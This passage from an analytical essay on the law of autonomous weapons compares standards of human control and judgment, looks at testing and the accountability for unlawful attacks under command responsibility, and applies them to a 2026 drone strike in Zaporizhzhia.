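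A requirement for "judgment" is easier to satisfy than one for "control". A commander who studies the situation and launches a weapon has exercised judgment, even if he can't stop it afterwards. Human Rights Watch similarly said in 2016 that control is more likely to include the power to reverse a machine's decision. The United States and Israel preferred "judgment" in the Geneva talks. Israel argued that a requirement of meaningful human control was unnecessary because its weapons already contained appropriate human judgment, which people exercise during design, testing and deployment. This is close to Corn's view of when the important decisions are made.

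The directive does not ban any type of weapon. A writer in Lawfare says many people, even inside the Pentagon, wrongly believe that it does, and explains that the policy only determines which systems need an extra formal review before development. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 version, it said that, among other requirements, a weapon must have shown appropriate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". So the directive combines something like Corn's standards with a loose requirement of human judgment in the field.

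Corn cites the 2012 version of the directive as a model for his second safeguard. He interprets it as requiring an autonomous weapon to be capable of judgment analogous to a human's when distinction and proportionality are at stake. But the directive's central sentence is about the judgment of commanders and operators, so a weapon with no judgment could comply with it.

The policy is under revision, so the 2023 wording may be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, who treats the existing directive as the Pentagon's core policy on the subject, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with questions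 about any revision that shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. The deadline fell on 3 September, and that week a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump's AI mandate*, still described the revision as an opportunity for the Pentagon.

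The memorandum requires military artificial intelligence to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Someone who watches a weapon's results and adjusts it the next day could meet that definition, but Roff and Moyes would not call this control over an attack.

Congress may put the older phrase into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of this year's defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses artificial intelligence to plan attacks, and would make some of the directive's testing procedures law. The bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

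### The landmine and the ship's gun

Corn's two examples of older autonomous weapons show that these standards are closer in practice than they sound. Neither the anti-personnel landmine nor the Phalanx, a ship's anti-missile gun, can tell a soldier from a civilian, yet most states have banned the mine and hardly anyone objects to the Phalanx. Corn explains the difference by where each weapon works. A mine lies in the ground where a farmer or a child may step on it, while the Phalanx reacts to something flying low and very fast towards a warship at sea, which is almost always a missile.

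According to Human Rights Watch, the objection to mines is that no person decides when they explode. The 1997 treaty bans mines that the victim sets off but permits those that a soldier detonates by remote control after checking who is there. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them.

The Phalanx fits Corn's explanation better, since nobody approves each shot, but supporters of human control can still account for it. Horowitz and Scharre say that humans control such defensive systems, which at least 30 countries have, through the rules for their use, the decision to switch them on and the crew's ability to switch them off. For both weapons, safety comes from limiting where the weapon works, for how long and against what. Corn would write these limits into the statement of task and purpose, while his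 opponents would make them part of a commander's control.

The Group of Governmental Experts has reached a similar position. Under its guiding principles, drafted in 2018 and completed in 2019, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and "human-machine interaction" at various stages of a weapon's life should ensure compliance with the law. The principles do not mention meaningful human control, and Corn could accept them unchanged. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. By 2025 the Dutch chair's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" but omitting "meaningful".

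Some supporters of strong rules would also drop the word "meaningful". A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls it too vague and too contentious, and proposes "mindful" to stress deliberate, conscious judgment. But changing the adjective would not specify how much a commander must know before launching a weapon.

### A radar hunter in the desert and in the city

Corn lists suppressing enemy air defences among the tasks an army might give an autonomous weapon. Suppose a commander launches a loitering weapon, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It will patrol an uninhabited square of desert, 20 kilometres on each side, for two hours and attack anything that emits a signal matching one in its library of military radar signals.

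This is an easy case under Corn's test because the task is narrow, the signal is good evidence of a military objective, and the weapon could harm almost nobody by accident. Lawyers could approve the weapon for such areas once trials showed that it recognised the signals reliably. It would also pass Horowitz and Scharre's test, because the commander knows what it will attack, where and for how long.

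Roff and Moyes would hesitate to accept the weapon's patrol if the square contains three radar sites several kilometres apart, because the patrol might count as three attacks rather than one, and a person would then have to order each. Human Rights Watch's 2016 position is stricter, and the patrol would have more trouble meeting it because the weapon chooses which radar to attack. The treaty that campaigners now propose would be easier to satisfy, because it would regulate autonomous weapons that people can meaningfully control and that do not target human beings.

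Now the commander wants to send the same weapon over a city, where the enemy has parked a radar beside an apartment block. The radar emits the same signal as in the desert and is still a lawful target, but the weapon cannot detect the families next door. The commander doesn't know at launch which radar will switch on, or who will be near it an hour later. Corn says that a weapon for use in a population centre would need "a very different cognitive capacity", so approval for the desert would not extend to the city. Meaningful human control would require the commander to judge the attack, and he would lack the information to do so. Both tests would bar this weapon from the city unless he could establish beforehand that every possible radar site was clear of civilians.

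They disagree about a more capable weapon. Suppose engineers add cameras and software that estimates how many civilians a strike would harm and compares this with the military value of the radar, and the weapon passes every trial that Corn's standards require. Corn would let the commander launch it over the city. Roff and Moyes would require the weapon to show a person each target and wait for an order. Horowitz and Scharre's test might or might not permit the launch. Proof that the weapon assessed proportionality well might count as information about the weapon, but they also report the view that weighing lives is a moral judgment people should make themselves.

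Under the requirement to wait, the weapon has to give up the attack if the enemy jams its link to the operator, and the radar goes on guiding missiles at friendly aircraft. Whether the requirement is worth that risk depends partly on how much anyone can trust the trials.

### How much testing can prove

Corn believes that experts can check software to "a degree of certainty" well beyond what is possible with people. Arithmetic partly supports him. He names no number, but suppose a state wants fewer than 1 unlawful attack in 100. A weapon with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 100 would pass *n* independent trials in a row with a probability of 0.99 to the power *n*. For 100 trials this is about 37%, so a weapon that fails this standard could easily produce a clean record. The probability drops below 5% only at 299 trials, so testers need about 300 trials without an error to be 95% confident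 that the error rate is below 1 in 100. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000.

Corn is right to the extent that a weapon's program can be tested more thoroughly than a soldier. Engineers can run the program through thousands of simulated trials and then install it in every weapon of the type. No army could stage 300 moral dilemmas for every recruit, and even if it did, each recruit's results would apply only to that recruit.

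But the result holds only for the conditions of the trials, so 300 clean runs in the desert are not evidence of how the weapon would perform in a city. If the standard has to hold separately in five kinds of terrain, by day and by night, with and without jamming, there are 20 combinations, and the testers need 6,000 clean runs. Simulations make this feasible, but then the conclusion is only as reliable as the simulation. The calculation also assumes that future encounters will resemble the trials, but an enemy who discovers what fools the weapon will exploit it repeatedly, and every copy will share the flaw. A murderous soldier endangers the people near him, whereas Horowitz and Scharre warn that a failing autonomous weapon might attack a large number of wrong targets.

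Measuring a failure rate is also different from debugging, which means finding the cause of an error and removing it. In its 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch doubts that engineers can always trace failures in systems that learn from data. If engineers retrain the system to correct one error, they may introduce another, and strictly speaking they have to measure the failure rate again from the start. The same applies to a weapon that keeps learning in use.

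Current policy suggests that testing methods are still immature. The White House memorandum gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standardised methods for testing artificial intelligence, and called for a test range. But it also ordered faster adoption, and Gallego worries about shortened testing. If the Pentagon cut a series of 300 trials to 100, a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 3%. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a cut, because the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

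Corn's own rule against fielding a weapon that nobody can validate would, with current methods, exclude most of the weapons his chapter is about.

### The person who only presses the button

Doubts about testing strengthen the case for keeping a person in charge of each attack, but only if that person really decides. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. This person does not control the attacks, despite firing every shot.

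Armies could drift into this without intending to. An officer who approves 100 computer-generated targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and if the computer is usually right, he will learn to agree with it. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that overconfidence in a system can bias human judgment. Human crews operated the American Patriot air-defence batteries that mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in the early weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, killing the men flying them.

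This gives Corn a good reply to anyone who thinks human approval makes an attack safe. A well-tested machine with strict limits on its use might protect civilians better than a tired officer clicking "approve". It is a weaker reply to Roff and Moyes, whose premise is that pressing a button without understanding is not control. To meet their standard, an army would have to give its officers the time and information to reject an attack, and accept fewer attacks per hour, even though speed is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons.

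## Who answers for an unlawful attack

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market to kill shoppers is a war criminal. Corn puts this point in a footnote because he considers it self-evident, and Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), the campaigners' fullest treatment of the subject, states the same rule. The dispute is about attacks that unlawfully kill people without anyone intending it.

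The state that used the weapon is still responsible for such an attack, and Human Rights Watch concedes that its responsibility is relatively easy to establish. But a state cannot be imprisoned. The "accountability gap" is the claim that, for some unlawful killings by an autonomous weapon, no court could fairly hold any individual liable.

### The operator, the programmer and the manufacturer

Human Rights Watch warned of this gap in *Losing Humanity* in 2012 and detailed its argument three years later. Suppose a weapon built to destroy military trucks attacks an ambulance. The weapon has no intentions and punishment would mean nothing to it, so a prosecutor has to look for a human defendant.

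The operator switched the weapon on but did not choose the ambulance as its target. A crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act, so Human Rights Watch thinks a court could convict the operator only if he had deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. The programmer is further removed from the attack. He may have been one of many, and may have written his part of the software years earlier without foreseeing that it would confuse an ambulance with a truck. The operator and the programmers both gave the machine something like orders, so each can blame the other.

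Victims might sue the manufacturer instead. Human Rights Watch examined American law, which it considered unusually favourable to plaintiffs, and found that such lawsuits had little chance of success. A military contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not hide a danger it knew about. Contractors are also immune from claims about wartime activities. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, claims against both the US government and the maker of the air-defence system failed because of this wartime immunity.

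Even without immunity, victims would still have to prove a defect. The law of armed conflict tolerates some incidental civilian deaths, so a civilian's death doesn't prove that the weapon malfunctioned. A no-fault scheme, like those for people injured by vaccines, would avoid this problem by paying victims without establishing who was to blame. Human Rights Watch sees that as a weakness because it wants punishment, both to deter others and to acknowledge that someone wronged the victim.

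### Yamashita and the duty to know

The commander is the most promising defendant, because the law already holds commanders liable for some crimes they did not order. The leading case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops murdered thousands of civilians. American prosecutors charged him with failing to control his troops, so they did not have to prove that he had ordered the killings. A military commission sentenced him to death, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld its authority to try him. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, partly because the American offensive had wrecked Yamashita's ability to control his troops. Corn traces the "should have known" theory of command responsibility to this decision and notes that it has been controversial ever since.

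Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, contains a modern version. It makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if three conditions hold:

- He knew that they were committing or about to commit the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known".
- He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution.
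- The crimes resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

Lawyers disagree about how far a commander's duty to investigate extends. Human Rights Watch, relying on the case law of earlier tribunals, says the duty begins only when he receives alarming information. The US Army lawyer Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), says he must also seek out whatever information is reasonably available. A commander who never asks how a weapon performed in its trials could be liable under Miller's standard but might escape liability under the narrower one.

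Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying this doctrine to an autonomous weapon. First, a commander answers for a subordinate's crime, but a machine cannot commit a crime because it has no intentions. Second, the commander may lack the necessary knowledge. If one robot mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it is unclear whether he is on notice about every robot with the same software, or about other kinds of error. Third, he cannot punish a machine, and it may act too fast for him to stop it. Fourth, he may lose effective control if the enemy jams his link to the weapon. Murphy raised a similar objection in Yamashita's case.

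The first obstacle arises only if the machine is treated as a subordinate. If it is a weapon, the attack is the commander's own, and he can be guilty even if nobody else committed a crime. Human Rights Watch answers that this changes little, because he would still not have foreseen the harm. That is fair, but it makes the gap look less new, since a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for an army truck has usually committed no war crime either. Human Rights Watch compares the machine with a soldier who can go to prison for his crimes, but a machine has no malice, so its wrongful killings are more like a soldier's mistakes than murder.

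The machine's mistakes differ from a soldier's in one way that matters for blame. An official examined the weapon's performance months or years before the attack and decided that it was good enough. Corn's proposal focuses on this official, whom Human Rights Watch leaves out of its list of possible defendants.

### Liability for the official who approved the weapon

Corn starts from the premise that command responsibility is meant to prevent crimes through the commander's influence on his subordinates. Commanders who know they may go to prison for crimes they should have foreseen have a strong reason to train their troops in the law, consult legal advisers and respond quickly to misconduct. A commander who does all this has met his responsibility, and any crime that still occurs is one he could not reasonably have foreseen.

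A field commander has no such influence over the weapon Corn imagines. Punishing him for its decisions would be unfair and would not improve the next weapon. The official who approved the weapon could have demanded better tests or refused to buy it. Corn would therefore hold that official liable instead, which he calls "procurement responsibility".

Under Corn's rule, the official who approves a weapon would be responsible for a violation of the law of armed conflict that it produces if the review before approval was "objectively insufficient" to ensure compliance. He would not have to know about the flaw, as long as a proper review would have revealed it. Corn wants responsibility to fall on the official who makes the decision rather than the engineers or lawyers who advise him. He expects fear of prosecution to make officials cautious.

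Corn admits that existing law does not support this. Command responsibility presupposes authority over the people who commit the crimes, and a procurement official rarely commands anyone. He writes that the doctrine's foundation "will not support the weight" of the change, but argues that its purpose justifies extending it. He is less clear about whether the field commander would also be responsible. In one passage he would apply the doctrine to procurement officials "and not only to fielding commanders". In another he says the right level is the procuring commander and not the one in the field. The first version is safer, since a commander might send a weapon approved for the desert into a city.

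### What the proposal leaves open

Holding procurement officials responsible would narrow the gap but not close it. If the review was sound and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, neither the official nor anyone else is liable.

Failures that people foresee and accept are harder to excuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon makes one wrongful attack in every 1,000 uses and that this satisfies the national standard. If the army uses it 10,000 times, the official can expect about ten wrongful attacks, though he can't say where they will happen. But the review was sufficient under that standard, so under Corn's rule he would probably answer for none of them. A lenient standard would therefore protect officials unless the courts judged independently whether a review was sufficient.

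The lack of an underlying crime is a problem for Corn too. Command responsibility attributes a subordinate's crime to a superior, and Corn never explains whose crime a court would attribute to the official. He avoids the difficulty by referring to a "violation" that the weapon produces. The simplest fix would be a new offence of approving a weapon after an inadequate review if the weapon then kills unlawfully. The official would be guilty of his own negligence, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the machine had a guilty mind. But legislatures or treaty negotiators would have to create the offence, and victims' families might consider a conviction for a careless review a poor substitute for a conviction for killing.

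Many of these officials would be civilians, and Article 28 supports Corn's position less for them than his summary of the doctrine suggests. It applies the "should have known" standard to military commanders, but a civilian superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. An official who never read a worrying test report might therefore escape liability, so Corn's rule would need to be stricter for civilians than the present law is.

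Someone would also have to prosecute, and the evidence would be in test records and internal memoranda, which governments usually keep secret. Human Rights Watch points out that even ordinary command responsibility cases typically depend on a state handing over internal military evidence. Under Corn's scheme, a government would have to put a senior official on trial for approving a weapon that the government had wanted and was probably still using. Corn does not say who would bring the case. The threat of prosecution will not make officials careful if they do not believe it, so this omission weakens the main argument for his proposal.

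### Keeping the commander responsible

Anderson broadly agreed in 2014 that legal confidence in such a weapon has to come from its design and procurement. But he saw nothing unusual in commanders relying on a system they cannot check themselves. Pilots who fire missiles over the horizon and ships' crews who fire at coordinates also rely on information from others.

If Anderson was also right to doubt that machines as advanced as those Corn described were coming, there is less reason to move liability away from the commander. A drone that recognises tanks has little judgment to reshape, and the commander still decides where and when to use it.

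Building on this kind of decision, Miller defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. She must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least when and where it operates, and have its unexpected actions investigated effectively. She does not have to approve each shot, so this definition is looser than the one most campaigners favour.

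Miller's example is a weapon that destroys tanks but mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Miller thinks she could be criminally liable if she let it operate in a town without such controls and it destroyed a bus. If her superiors had exaggerated its reliability, they might face discipline for failing to train her properly, but that would not excuse her if she should have known better. Command responsibility extends to senior civilian leaders, so Miller's scheme also covers some of the people Corn wants to hold responsible.

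Miller accepts that nobody is liable for a truly unforeseeable failure, but denies that this is a loophole unique to autonomous weapons. For example, an unexpected fault may send a satellite-guided bomb into a house. If the commander reasonably trusted the bomb, she has probably not broken the law, but she must have the fault investigated. Miller considers a failure foreseeable once it has happened, so if she ignores the fault and keeps using the bombs where they might malfunction, she can be liable for the harm that follows.

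This works well for a recurring fault, and it limits what Human Rights Watch calls an "accountability-free period" before the commander is on notice. It works less well for software that can fail in many unrelated ways, because each new kind of failure may count as a first occurrence. If investigators cannot find the cause, Miller says, the commander would probably have to restrict the weapon sharply or stop using it. He also leaves the problem of the missing crime unsolved, because he relies on rules about subordinates' crimes without explaining how they apply when the subordinate is a machine.

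### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three people. One was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, who had tried to run. Kramer (2026) reports in The New York Times that the drone was navigating towards a gas station. Experts cited in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

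The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, describes a group of about six drones that were not transmitting radio signals. They had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers worth a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station, where it picks out an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider, this one failed to get around a building near the station.

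On this account, a person chose the gas station and the drone crashed before reaching it, so the drone did not choose the three people who died.

Under present law, liability depends largely on whether the gas station was a lawful target. A gas station is normally a civilian object, though it could become a lawful target if, for example, it was fuelling army vehicles. If the planners knew that it was purely civilian, they committed a war crime by directing an attack at it, even if the drone never arrived. Their commander could be liable for ordering the attack, or under Article 28 for failing to prevent it. Article 28 requires a crime by subordinates, and the commander's human subordinates would have committed one. The choice of target may well have been deliberate policy, since PBS's *Ukraine hit a Russian oil refinery for the second time* reports that Russian forces have increasingly targeted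 Ukrainian gas stations.

If the station was a lawful target, the case is harder. The crash might then resemble Miller's stray bomb, and a prosecutor would have to show that the attackers expected clearly excessive civilian harm or knew they could not direct the drone reliably. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If earlier drones had crashed in the same way and the commanders knew, they could not easily call this crash unforeseeable.

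Under Corn's proposal, the official who approved the drone would also answer for the attack. Sending an experimental system into an inhabited city suggests that any review was inadequate, though nobody outside Russia knows whether there was one. There may have been no such official, because the computers are cheap enough that a unit could have fitted them to its drones itself. Corn's reason for moving liability away from the commander is also weak here, because this drone recognised objects but did not reason like a soldier, and somebody in the field probably chose its destination.

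The effect of a treaty requiring meaningful human control would depend on its wording. A rule that a person must be able to intervene in time would forbid a drone that nobody can contact after launch. Under Miller's definition, the operators' choice of a destination would count in their favour, but they would also have needed to understand how badly the drone might steer around buildings. Under either rule, the state would be responsible for a breach, but individuals could be imprisoned only if the treaty or national law also made the conduct a crime. The treaty would bind Russia only if it joined, and in November it resisted binding rules.

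Ukraine and the International Criminal Court can both prosecute war crimes committed on Ukrainian territory, although Russia is not a member of the court. Either would need a defendant, but the published accounts do not name the unit, the commander or anyone who approved the drone. They also do not establish whether the gas station served the army, or what the operators knew about the drone's earlier flights. The reporters examined the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article.
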